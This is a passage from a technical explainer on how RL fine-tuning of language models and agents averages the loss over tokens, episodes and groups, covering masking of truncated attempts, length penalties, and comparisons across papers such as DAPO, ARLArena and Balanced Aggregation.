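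The first version still rewards the agent for finishing, because the other attempts score better in comparison with the cut-off one. The second version ignores the cut-off attempt entirely but loses some groups. Gao and colleagues, who trained *MintAct* on phone and desktop tasks, use the second version. They mask attempts affected by a crashed environment, an invalid state or a timeout, because the reward would record a failure that the agent didn't cause. They don't list using up all the turns as a reason for masking.

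### Where the masked weight goes

Masking removes tokens from the loss, but the effect on the remaining tokens depends on the denominator. Token-mean divides by the number of unmasked tokens, so when the code masks some of them, the coefficient of every other token rises. Gao and colleagues use a denominator that doesn't depend on the mask. Without the terms for clipping and importance ratios, their loss is

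$$L = \frac{1}{S}\sum_i\sum_t m_{i,t}\,\ell_{i,t}, \qquad S = \min\left(\max_i |y_i|,\; L_{\text{cap}}\right)$$

Here $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for tokens in the loss and 0 for masked ones, $|y_i|$ is the length of response $i$, and $L_{\text{cap}}$ is a constant. Masking a token removes its contribution without shifting its weight to other tokens.

The table shows how masking half the repairs affects the four-grader run when the whole run is treated as one batch. The first two rows are relative to the same rule without masking.

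| | Token-mean | Denominator independent of the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of each remaining token | 1.35 | 1 |
| Total weight in the batch | 1 | 0.74 |
| Test suite's share of that weight | 35% | 35% |
| Answer checker's share of that weight | 28% | 28% |

Both columns have the same shares and differ only in step size, so a denominator that ignores the mask doesn't preserve the test suite's share of the batch.

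The denominator in *MintAct* changes how much one batch counts relative to another. If a backend failure forces the code to mask 60% of the tokens in a batch, token-mean still gives the batch its full weight, spread over the remaining 40% of the tokens. The *MintAct* denominator would give that batch 40% of its normal weight. This is useful when environments fail often, because the batches that lose the most episodes also have the least reliable gradients. An optimizer such as AdamW cancels part of the effect, as it does with other changes of scale between batches.

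The denominator $S$ in *MintAct* is the length of the longest response in the batch, up to a cap. In a batch of short tasks, $S$ can be smaller, which makes each token's coefficient larger. If every batch contains a response longer than the cap, $S$ stays the same throughout training.

With prompt-mean, however, the choice of denominator does change the shares within a batch, because each group is normalized separately. If the code masks half the attempts at every bug and divides by the tokens that remain in each group, the weight of the masked attempts shifts to the other attempts at the same bug. The test suite then keeps its 10% of the loss weight, provided that at least one attempt at each bug survives. If the code instead divides by the group's token count before masking, the test suite loses half its weight and its share falls to about 5%.

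### A penalty on length

After overlong filtering, *DAPO* added a soft penalty that grows as an answer approaches the limit. For an answer $y$ with $|y|$ tokens, it is

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[8pt] -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

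The limit $L_{\max}$ was 20,480 tokens, and the interval $L_{\text{cache}}$ in which the penalty grows was 4,096. An answer of up to 16,384 tokens receives no penalty, and an answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the interval, receives −0.5. The penalty is added to the correctness reward of +1 or −1, so at 18,432 tokens a correct answer receives +0.5 and a wrong one −1.5. Even at the limit, a correct answer receives 0, more than any wrong answer. The AIME score rose from 38 to 41 with this change.

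A length penalty doesn't change the number of tokens in the loss or their coefficients, so the penalized episode's loss weight stays the same. The penalty changes that episode's advantage, and it also changes the advantages of the other episodes in the group because it lowers the group's mean reward.

A length penalty acts as a separate grader because it can create advantages in a group whose attempts all earned the same reward. If an agent fixes a bug in all four attempts, each earns a reward of 1, so the advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the update. If the developer subtracts 0.5 from the reward of the longest attempt, the mean falls to 0.875. The three shorter attempts now have advantages of +0.125 and the longest has −0.375. The group now affects the update, but it only trains the agent to be brief. A developer who lists the group under "test suite" would credit the tests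 with advantages that come entirely from the length penalty.

If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, the advantages become +0.58 and −1.73. Rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 would give the same advantages, so the longest success is suppressed as strongly as a failure would have been. The size of the penalty makes no difference here, so subtracting 0.01 instead of 0.5 would give the same result.

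*DAPO* avoids this case because it discards groups according to the number of correct answers rather than the total reward. It discards an all-correct group even if the episodes differ in length. Code that checks whether the total rewards are identical would keep the group if length penalties made those rewards differ.

In a group with mixed outcomes, both the test results and the length penalty affect the advantages. If two of four attempts pass and the penalty takes 0.5 from the longer success, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The shorter success then has an advantage of +0.625 and the longer one +0.125, while without the penalty both would have +0.5. Training still reinforces the longer success, but only a fifth as strongly as the shorter one.

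The averaging rule then determines how much these advantages count. In the example of the four successes, say three took 20,000 tokens and the longest took 60,000. If we multiply each attempt's weight by the absolute size of its advantage, the longest attempt accounts for half of the total under episode-mean and three quarters under token-mean. Token-mean therefore makes the same penalty considerably stronger against long episodes.

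*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* applies *DAPO*'s length penalty to agents that use tools. Its two improved recipes include the penalty and loosen the clipping, so comparing them with the baseline, which does neither, doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. The paper also defines a reward that favours longer episodes by adding 0.1 for each tool call, up to a limit.

For an agent, the developer also has to decide which tokens count towards the length. If $|y|$ includes tool output, a command that prints a 10,000-token log can trigger the penalty even though the agent wrote only one line. Counting only generated tokens avoids this, but the penalty no longer reflects how close the agent is to filling its context window.

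### Penalties on behaviour instead of length

Tang and colleagues subtract points for particular kinds of wasted effort. A judging model scores the final answer from 0 to 1, and the training code then takes off 0.10 for each of these:

- The agent failed after fewer than three tool calls.
- In an unsuccessful episode, the agent used up the token budget of a turn without calling a tool or giving a correct answer.
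- In an unsuccessful episode, the agent kept repeating stock phrases that indicate stalled reasoning.
- The agent repeated a search, or made one with nearly the same words, whether or not the episode succeeded.

A fully correct answer earns an extra 0.10 if the environment never had to instruct the agent to use a tool. An episode gets a reward of zero if the agent makes several tool calls in one round.

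None of these penalties depends on the total length of the episode, and the first one applies only to episodes that are too short. An agent that needs 60 turns to find the right answer receives no penalty if it doesn't repeat its searches.

The code also sets any negative reward to zero, so that an episode with several tool calls in one round can't outrank one that follows the rules. This weakens the penalties considerably, because an answer the judge scores 0 gets a reward of 0 with or without deductions. A group of answers that all score 0 therefore produces no gradient, however much the agent looped in some of them. The deductions for unsuccessful episodes matter only when the answer earned partial credit.

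The penalty for repeated searches, like a length penalty, can make an all-correct group contribute to the update again. If four fully correct episodes earn the bonus and one of them repeats a search, the rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.0. Tang and colleagues compare each episode with the average of the others and don't divide by the standard deviation, so the episode with the repeated search has an advantage of −0.10 and the others have about +0.03. Under GRPO, which does divide by it, the penalized episode's advantage would be −1.73. Tang and colleagues chose their method mainly to avoid amplifying small variations in the judge's scores, but it also avoids amplifying small penalties.

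### Forcing the model to finish

A forced ending stops the model's reasoning early enough to leave room for an answer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* interrupts the reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, so that the model learns to cope with different lengths, and inserts the text: "Okay, time is up. Let me stop thinking and formulate a final answer now." A marker then closes the reasoning, and the model has a budget of about 2,000 tokens to write its answer.

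The interrupted episode stays in the loss, and its reward depends on whether the answer is correct. The episode can't run far past the interruption, which also limits its weight under token-mean. The inserted sentence should stay out of the loss under the usual masking rule, because the model didn't generate it.

The paper compared interruptions with a length penalty in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The penalty had the same form as *DAPO*'s, with a limit of 14,000 tokens and an interval of 2,000, but applied only to correct answers. Replacing the interruptions with this penalty didn't improve performance. The runs used math problems, where a model can usually give some answer when interrupted, but an agent interrupted while rewriting several files may have nothing usable to submit.

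Interruptions don't prevent every truncation, because the model may keep writing after the inserted sentence. In runs with 768 episodes per batch, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that training usually became unstable once 10–15% of episodes were truncated, and performance didn't recover without intervention. With the paper's final recipe, the truncation rate stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. In a larger model it stayed below 2%, perhaps because larger models more reliably follow the instruction to stop.

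The paper links the instability to the loss of truncated episodes from the batch. But losing 15% of 768 episodes leaves about 650, and a stable run with only 512 per batch reached nearly the same performance as one with 768. The comparison is loose because the 512-episode run used the final recipe and the unstable runs didn't, but it suggests that the smaller batch alone wasn't the problem. Truncation may have risen because the model was already producing worse output, which fits the paper's advice to treat rising truncation as a warning sign.

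If an agent changes files or other parts of an environment, the grader can inspect its work so far without forcing it to give an answer. Yang and colleagues run a task's checks when the agent finishes or reaches a limit. The reward depends on how many checks pass, so partly finished work can earn partial credit. With this kind of grading, repairs cut off at 32,000 tokens in the four-grader run could still receive different rewards, and their 36% of the loss weight would then produce a gradient.

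### Should reaching the limit count as a failure?

The main objection to masking is that it hides real failures. If an agent repeats the same command until it runs out of turns, masking the episode means training never discourages the repetition. Masking can also make this behaviour more likely. Suppose one of four attempts succeeds, one submits a wrong answer, and two reach the limit and are left out of both the loss and the group's mean. The success has an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong answer −0.5. As the wrong answer becomes less likely, some of its probability can shift to attempts that never submit anything.

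*Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025), which trains an agent to search through long records, makes the opposite choice and gives a reward of −1 to any episode that exceeds the turn limit without submitting an answer. Submitted answers earn a reward based on a judge's verdict and their overlap with the correct answer, so even a poor answer should score better than none. The penalty is meant to teach the agent to recognize when it has enough information and stop searching.

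However, the developer chose the limit, and an agent can reach it while doing everything right. If a repair needs 50 turns and the limit is 40, a reward of −1 for reaching the limit discourages every sensible step the agent took, along with whatever slowed it down. It may also teach the agent to avoid careful work, such as running the tests again before submitting. *DAPO* and *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* use masks because of this concern.

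The six-point gain in *DAPO* is evidence that masking all truncated answers works better than punishing all of them, at least in math with a limit of about 20,000 tokens. That may not hold for agents, whose episodes are cut off for different reasons. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* reports that responses over the length limit usually come from repetitive output, which training could reasonably discourage, but its mask treats them the same way as long exploration that runs out of turns. A developer could punish detected repetition and mask only the other cut-off episodes. If many of those contain sound work, raising the limit or grading partial progress would let the model learn from them, which masking prevents.

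## What happens when long episodes fail more often than short ones?

Long attempts tend to fail more often than short ones, even when no limit cuts them off. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) grouped models' answers on six math benchmarks by length and found that longer answers were more often wrong, including complete answers well short of the 32,000-token limit.

Failed agent episodes also tend to be longer than successful ones. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* reports turn counts for four models that solve math problems with Python, and for one of them on a coding task and on WebShop. Failed episodes had more turns on average in all six cases. For a 3-billion-parameter model on math, failures averaged 3.15 turns and successes 2.38.

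Retries are one reason long episodes fail more often than short ones. In the paper's main training run, the model called a tool again in the next turn after 89% of failed first calls and 12% of successful ones. It wrote a median of another 2,048 tokens after a failed first call and another 107 after a successful one.

These averages combine attempts at different problems, and a hard problem can produce both longer attempts and more failures. GRPO compares attempts at the same prompt, so the effect on its advantages depends on whether failed attempts are longer than successful ones within a group.

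### How length upsets the balance

Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, the advantages of a group's $N$ episodes add up to zero. With $s$ as the standard deviation,

$$\sum_i A_i = \frac{1}{s}\left(\sum_i R_i - N\bar R\right) = 0$$

Episode-mean gives every episode the same weight, so the positive and negative advantages still cancel in the loss. Token-mean weights each advantage by the episode's length $n_i$, and Fan and colleagues derive what remains. Because the mean advantage is zero,

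$$\operatorname{Cov}(n,A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (n_i-\bar n)\,A_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_i A_i - \frac{\bar n}{N}\sum_i A_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_i A_i$$

and so

$$\sum_i n_i A_i = N\operatorname{Cov}(n,A)$$

The imbalance is $N$ times the covariance of length and advantage. Token-mean also divides by the group's $N\bar n$ tokens, so the weighted sum of advantages is $\operatorname{Cov}(n,A)/\bar n$. This sum is negative if failures are longer than successes. With graded rewards, it can also be negative when long episodes fail no more often than short ones but score lower when they fail.

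In a hypothetical group of eight episodes, four succeed at 10,000 tokens each and four fail at 30,000 tokens each. Rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure give advantages of +1 and −1.

| | Token-mean | Episode-mean |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the four successes | 25% | 50% |
| Weight of the four failures | 75% | 50% |
| Weighted sum of advantages | −0.5 | 0 |
| Coefficient of a token in a success | 1/160,000 | 1/80,000 |
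| Coefficient of a token in a failure | 1/160,000 | 1/240,000 |

Successes contain 40,000 tokens and failures contain 120,000, so under token-mean three quarters of the weight goes to making the agent's actions less likely and one quarter to making them more likely. The covariance is −10,000, and eight times that is −80,000, which equals the tokens in successes minus the tokens in failures.

### Does the imbalance do any harm?

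Fan and colleagues argue that extra suppression makes the model's output more random. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. If the model sampled token $a$, one step of size $\eta$ changes the gap between its logit and that of any other token $j$ by

$$\Delta(z_a - z_j) = \eta\,A\,\bigl(1-\pi(a)+\pi(j)\bigr)$$

An update with a negative advantage moves probability from the sampled token to the alternatives. If the sampled token was already likely, this makes the distribution flatter.

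However, *DAPO* reported a rise in randomness in math training under episode-mean. The formula describes one token at a time, and suppressing a long stretch of gibberish may make the model's output less random overall.

In theory, the imbalance also isn't necessarily an error. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, so the weighted advantages don't need to cancel. The fixed-constant sum has the same imbalance as token-mean, but its expected gradient points in the right direction, apart from the effect of scaling the advantages.

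The choice of baseline does affect how noisy the gradient is. If the squared size of an episode's gradient grows in proportion to its length, the least noisy choice is to subtract the length-weighted mean reward,

$$b = \frac{\sum_i n_i R_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

*LegalOne* (2026), which describes a family of models for legal reasoning, uses this baseline because the ordinary mean penalizes long failures too heavily. In the invented group, $b$ is 0.25 instead of 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, before any division by a standard deviation. Under token-mean, the successes contribute 25% × 0.75 and the failures 75% × 0.25, which are equal in size. The uncorrected ALFWorld runs of Zhang and colleagues count rewards by turn, which nearly balances the loss for the same reason.

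### Why episode-mean can lengthen failures

Episode-mean keeps successes and failures in balance, but it has the length bias that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identified. A token in a 30,000-token failure has a third of the coefficient of a token in a 10,000-token failure, and this weaker per-token penalty can let failed episodes grow longer.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) links this growth to training on wrong answers. It found that a supervised fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and incorrect responses than when trained only on correct ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that, with GRPO's episode-mean, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers were much longer than its correct ones.

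*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* explains that high accuracy pushes the average response length down, because most updates then reinforce successes, while low accuracy pushes it up.

Favoring short answers can hurt when a complete answer has to be long, as in *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which trains a vision model for images crowded with objects. Early in training, short answers were more likely to have a positive advantage. Episode-mean would have given their tokens larger updates, pushing the model further toward listing fewer objects, so the paper uses Dr. GRPO's fixed constant instead.

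Several papers raise the opposite concern, that token-mean makes responses longer. *What Broke & Why* warns that it rewards length regardless of correctness. *Ring-Zero* (2026), on reinforcement learning with a trillion-parameter model, reports that responses kept getting longer under a token-level loss, and that a 32,000-token window produced answers nearly twice as long as a 16,000-token window did, for little extra reward. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also reports longer responses from *DAPO* than from GRPO.

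Token-mean doesn't reward length in general, because it enlarges the update from a long failure as much as from a long success. These experiments also don't isolate the effect of the averaging rule. The comparison of two window sizes in *Ring-Zero* doesn't test it, and *DAPO* differs from GRPO in several ways besides averaging. Any of these rules can lengthen responses if longer attempts score better.

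### Averaging successes and failures separately

Huang and colleagues criticize both rules. Token-mean makes the balance between reinforcement and suppression depend on response length, a problem they call sign-length coupling. Episode-mean removes this coupling but gives too little weight to the tokens of long responses.

Their method, Balanced Aggregation, divides each group into episodes with positive and negative advantages. It averages over the tokens in each subset, then weights the two averages by the number of episodes. For a group of $G$ episodes with $k$ successes, let $T_+$ be the number of tokens in the successes and $T_-$ the number in the failures. The loss is

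$$L = \frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{T_+}\sum_{i:\,A_i>0}\sum_t \ell_{i,t} \;+\; \frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{T_-}\sum_{i:\,A_i<0}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO's advantages are $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ for a success and $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$ for a failure. Multiplying each by its subset's weight gives both the same magnitude, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, so reinforcement and suppression balance for any mixture of outcomes. For graded rewards, a more general version weights each subset by its total advantage instead of its number of episodes.

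In the invented group, Balanced Aggregation gives the same weights as episode-mean, because all the successes have one length and all the failures have another. The weights would differ if three of the failures took 10,000 tokens and the fourth took 90,000, which would keep the failures' total at 120,000.

| | Token-mean | Episode-mean | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four successes of 10,000 tokens | 25% | 50% | 50% |
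| Three failures of 10,000 tokens | 18.75% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| One failure of 90,000 tokens | 56.25% | 12.5% | 37.5% |

Under Balanced Aggregation, the long failure no longer dominates the group, but it has three times the weight it would have under episode-mean. The method therefore only partly addresses Fan and colleagues' concern that a few long episodes can dominate an update. It also makes a short failure's weight depend on the lengths of the other episodes in its subset. Each 10,000-token failure has a third of the weight of a success of the same length, because its subset includes a very long failure.

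Huang and colleagues compared the rules by training two models on two sets of math problems. Each run lasted 500 steps, and each step used 128 problems with sixteen answers per problem. The response limits were 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on five math benchmarks and one coding benchmark at the end of training, with the highest accuracy during training in brackets.

| Model and training set | Token-mean | Episode-mean | Balanced Aggregation |
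|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 33.6% (36.0%) | 34.5% (35.8%) | 34.2% (36.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 32.9% (35.4%) | 31.7% (34.1%) | 33.2% (34.2%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 43.6% (48.8%) | 44.8% (49.5%) | 47.0% (49.3%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 43.5% (48.4%) | 46.1% (48.1%) | 46.4% (48.8%) |

Balanced Aggregation finished first in three of the four settings, but it led by more than a point in only one. Across 16 comparisons that include a second measure, whether any of eight answers is correct, it came first in 10. In all four settings, token-mean lost the most accuracy between its peak and the end of training. The paper doesn't report how much results vary across training seeds, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

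Huang and colleagues propose a way to choose between the two older rules, token-mean and episode-mean. Token-mean should do better when episode lengths vary widely but successes and failures have similar average lengths, and episode-mean should do better when lengths vary little but failures are much longer than successes. Their measurements place Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the first situation and Qwen3-1.7B in the second. The accuracies match these predictions only loosely, since token-mean scored lower than episode-mean on one of the two training sets for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

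They also show that the policy loss for Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed far above zero under token-mean, as the covariance identity predicts when failures are longer. Token-mean still did comparatively well on this model, so an unbalanced loss is not by itself a sign that training will go badly. Agent episodes often combine widely varying lengths with long failures, and the proposed criterion does not cover that combination. All the training here was on single-turn math.

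### When length weighting turns against tool calls

Every tool call in a failed episode gets the episode's negative advantage, even if the call itself worked. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* adds up the advantages of all tool-call tokens, each multiplied by its loss coefficient, and calls the result aggregate tool credit. If this sum is negative, the update suppresses the sampled calls more than it reinforces them.

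Let episode $i$ have $m_i$ tool-call tokens among its $n_i$ generated tokens, in a batch of $N$ episodes. The tool credit under the two rules is

$$C_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_i m_i A_i}{\sum_i n_i}, \qquad C_{\text{episode}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{m_i}{n_i}A_i$$

and the difference is again a covariance with length:

$$C_{\text{token}} - C_{\text{episode}} = \frac{1}{\bar n}\operatorname{Cov}\left(n_i,\; \frac{m_i}{n_i}A_i\right)$$

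In the paper, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained with token-mean to solve math problems using Python. Validation accuracy rose to 39% at step 200 and then fell to 27% by step 500, below the 35% of a reference model without tools. The share of tool calls that ran successfully averaged 69% over the first 200 steps and 48% over the remaining 300.

The paper then calculated the tool credit in each of the 500 batches under both rules. In 368 of them, or 73.6%, the credit was positive with equal weight per episode and negative with token-mean. The reverse was true in only five. Token-mean therefore raised the share of batches with negative tool credit from 8.2% to 80.8%.

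Part of this shift occurs because the run normalized rewards over turns when computing advantages. When episodes have equal weight, this moves the total towards reinforcement, as happened with Mass Alignment alone on ALFWorld. The credit under episode-mean was therefore higher than it would have been with advantages computed over episodes. The calculation also reweights batches from a single token-mean run, so it can't show whether training with episode-mean would have prevented the decline.

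The paper's proposed method gives better evidence that negative tool credit does harm. It keeps token-mean, but when the tool-call tokens in a prompt's group have a negative average advantage, it adds enough to each token's advantage to bring the average to zero. Together with two other changes, this adjustment raised average accuracy on six math benchmarks from 28.6% to 33.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.9% to 43.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model. Removing only the tool-call adjustment lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 30.3%. A developer may therefore be able to protect tool use without changing how much long episodes weigh.

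### Reweighting tokens by their advantage

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar imbalance in *Connect the Dots*, where they train agents to solve a series of related tasks and write themselves hints in between. In an alchemy game, training with token-mean became unstable. The mean advantage over all tokens was negative from the start and kept falling. They suspect too much suppression caused the instability.

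The remedy applies only to batches with a negative mean advantage. It multiplies the gradient from each token by $\exp(A/\lambda)$, where $A$ is the token's advantage, so tokens with positive advantages count for more and those with negative advantages for less. For each batch, the code searches for the value of $\lambda$ that makes the reweighted advantages sum to about zero.

In the invented group, $\lambda$ would be about 1.82. The remedy would multiply tokens in successes by 1.73 and tokens in failures by 0.58, which changes their weights from 25% and 75% to 43% each. (The total is below 100% because the method doesn't rescale the weights afterwards.)

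Chen and colleagues keep $\lambda$ above 0.8 to avoid extreme multipliers, so the method can't correct every imbalance. They also don't divide advantages by the standard deviation, so the advantages in this group are +0.5 and −0.5. With these advantages, the method could balance failures up to about 3.5 times as long as the successes.

An experiment on the alchemy game compared three versions of GRPO. Ordinary GRPO had unstable rewards and a falling mean advantage, and removing its importance ratios made both problems worse. Adding the reweighting to the version without ratios produced the most stable training of the three.

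That last step isolates the effect of the reweighting but doesn't explain why it helped. With graded rewards, the exponential also favours the best successes over the good ones, an effect unrelated to length. The training also included length penalties, which lower the advantages of long episodes and so add to the imbalance. The comparison doesn't include episode-mean, which would have removed the imbalance within each group more directly.

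### Bias against long work, or pressure against wandering?

The four failures in the invented group might have taken 30,000 tokens because the agent kept reopening the same files. The successes needed only 10,000, so in that case the extra suppression under token-mean is useful, for the reason *DAPO* gives.

But the failures may have been long because the test environment crashed, and the agent ran out of turns after diagnosing and repairing the crash. The successes may have been short because their environments didn't crash. Token-mean would then put three quarters of the weight on discouraging attempts that included sensible repairs. The agent may learn to give up after an error, even though giving up would not have solved the task.

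This second problem would largely disappear with enough samples, because some attempts would recover from the crash and succeed, and their positive advantages would favour repairing over giving up. But a group of eight may contain no such attempt. Every action after the crash then has a negative advantage, including the best one available, and token-mean gives those actions more weight the longer the agent keeps trying.

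*When Credit Turns Against Tools* found higher retry rates in failed episodes. The retries may waste tokens, or they may be there because the episode ran into trouble. A developer could tell which by comparing attempts at the same task that met the same error. If the attempts that retried succeeded more often than those that stopped, the extra suppression is discouraging useful work.

The ALFWorld experiments test more directly whether the extra pressure helps. Failed attempts there can run to the turn limit, so pressure against wandering should be valuable. Yet episode-mean beat token-mean once Zhang and colleagues had corrected the advantages, so at least for those small models, the extra weight on long failures did more harm than good.

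## What have experiments found when the rules are compared?

Episode-mean did better in Zhang and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, but not in every other comparison of the averaging rules. Experiments also use the same label for different methods. "Sequence-level" can mean an average over whole episodes or over single turns, and in one study it comes with a different importance ratio.

### Math answers in a single turn

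*Part I* compared token-mean with episode-mean on the base version of Qwen3-8B, which had only been pretrained, and the aligned version, which its developer had trained further to follow instructions. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 128 math problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. Separate runs used easy and hard sets of 5,000 problems, and the paper measured accuracy on six math benchmarks.

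The base model learned faster and became more accurate with token-mean, especially on the hard problems. The aligned model usually did better with episode-mean. The paper's explanation is that an aligned model already reasons reliably, so weighting tokens equally is unnecessary or even harmful, but the comparison didn't test that explanation.

The length limit could also explain the difference. The aligned models wrote longer answers early in training, so more of their answers may have reached the 8,192-token limit and counted as wrong. Cut-off answers are the longest in a batch, and token-mean gives them the most weight. Neither rule had much room to help the aligned models, whose accuracy rose by only about 2% in the paper's baseline runs. The results are smoothed curves without final figures, so it's hard to judge how large the differences are.

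*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* used much more compute and added prompt-mean to the comparison. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math, with 48 problems per batch and sixteen answers per problem. Each answer could contain 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution. The paper then fitted a curve to the model's pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems:

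$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A change to the recipe can raise the ceiling or help the model approach it sooner.

Prompt-mean had the highest fitted ceiling of the three rules, so the final recipe uses it. The advantage is probably small, because the paper lists loss aggregation among the details that mainly affect efficiency without materially shifting the ceiling. By comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

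The ceiling is also extrapolated from fits that normally exclude about the first 1,500 GPU-hours. At this stage of the study, runs initially lasted 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, though stable ones continued longer.

All the problems in this comparison were math, so the groups probably had similar token counts, in which case prompt-mean and token-mean would differ little. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how prompt-mean would perform on a mixture of math and agent tasks.

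The math runs that tested Balanced Aggregation also don't show clearly whether token-mean or episode-mean is better. Episode-mean ended with the higher score in three of four settings, but by less than three points each time.

### Averaging over turns in *ARLArena*

*ARLArena* trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models separately on four tasks: ALFWorld, with at most 50 turns per episode; WebShop, with at most 15; Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with at most 15; and math problems with Python as a tool, with at most 5. The models could write up to 4,096 tokens per turn in math and 512 in the other tasks.

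The baseline was GRPO with token-mean, and the alternative was `seq-mean-token-mean`, which is row-mean here because the code stores each turn as its own row. The table gives success rates, including some from additional runs with an 8-billion-parameter model. For AIME, success means solving a problem in at least one of four attempts.

| Task | Model size | Token-mean | Row-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
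| ALFWorld | 4B | 62.4% | 72.6% |
| WebShop | 4B | 57.7% | 51.3% |
| Sokoban | 4B | 83.9% | 68.7% |
| AIME with Python | 4B | 50.0% | 27.6% |
| AIME 2025 with Python | 4B | 30.8% | 21.6% |
| ALFWorld | 8B | 50.9% | 49.3% |
| WebShop | 8B | 74.0% | 83.6% |

With the 4B models, row-mean did better on ALFWorld and worse on everything else. The paper suggests that row-mean does the most harm in tasks like math, where responses vary most in length, from brief solutions to extended reasoning. This is plausible for math, where a short tool call can follow a long stretch of reasoning. But row-mean also lowered success by 15 points on Sokoban, where a limit of 512 tokens per turn restricts how much lengths can vary.

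The 8B results reverse the 4B results on the two benchmarks tested at both sizes. On WebShop, row-mean was 6.4 points worse at 4B but 9.6 points better at 8B. On ALFWorld, it was ten points better at 4B but 1.6 points worse at 8B. The paper nevertheless describes the 8B results as consistent with the 4B ones and concludes that loss aggregation has a limited effect. A more cautious reading is that the effect can be large in a single run but has no consistent direction on these agent tasks.

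Even the ALFWorld gain at 4B is uncertain. In the main comparison, the token-mean baseline scores 62.36% and row-mean scores 72.61%, but a later table lists 72.61% as the baseline's score. If the later table is correct, the gain may not exist.

The experiment also doesn't show whether a long episode should weigh as much as a short one. Long episodes still outweigh short ones under row-mean, and in the pair of ALFWorld attempts that Zhang and colleagues describe, the failure has almost the same weight under both rules. If those lengths are typical, any real effect on ALFWorld would come mostly from shifting weight between long and short turns, and very little from shifting it between episodes of different lengths.

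### Whole episodes on software tasks

In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared token-mean with a true episode-mean by training models with 2 and 4 billion parameters to fix issues in code repositories. An episode earned a reward of 1 if the final patch passed all the required tests and 0 otherwise.

Their main recipe uses token-mean and penalizes responses of more than 2,048 tokens within a turn. They turned this penalty off to compare the averaging rules, and which rule did better then depended on the random seed. They give no figures for this comparison. They also measured success only on the training tasks, so the comparison can't show whether either rule leads to better results on new issues.

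The way they computed advantages also complicates the comparison. The model makes only one attempt at each issue, so there is no group average to subtract. The training code instead subtracts a baseline based on earlier results for the same task, then standardizes the advantages over all generated tokens in the batch. Leaving aside the penalties on individual turns, the standardized advantage of an episode is

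$$\hat A_i = \frac{A_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{\sum_i n_i A_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the episode's length and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over tokens. It follows that $\sum_i n_i \hat A_i = 0$, so reinforcement and suppression always balance under token-mean. Ruan and colleagues kept this standardization when they switched to episode-mean, and the weighted sum then becomes

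$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \hat A_i = \frac{\bar A - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar A$ is the plain average over episodes. This is positive when failures are longer than successes, because long failures pull $\mu$ down. Suppose a batch has four successes of 10,000 tokens and four failures of 30,000, and all the tasks have the same baseline. The standardized advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. Their weighted sum is zero under token-mean and +0.58 under episode-mean.

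The episode-mean runs therefore used advantages designed for token averaging. This doesn't necessarily make the runs worse, since Mass Alignment alone had a similar imbalance on ALFWorld and still beat the baseline. But a fairer comparison would standardize the advantages over episodes when the loss averages over episodes.

The optimizer may also reduce the difference between the rules. Ruan and colleagues built their recipe around Muon, which changes the gradient of each weight matrix before applying it. Such a gradient can be written as a sum of separate patterns of change, each with its own strength, called a singular value. In its ideal form, Muon keeps the patterns but gives them all equal strength:

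$$G = U\Sigma V^\top \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta W = -\eta\,UV^\top$$

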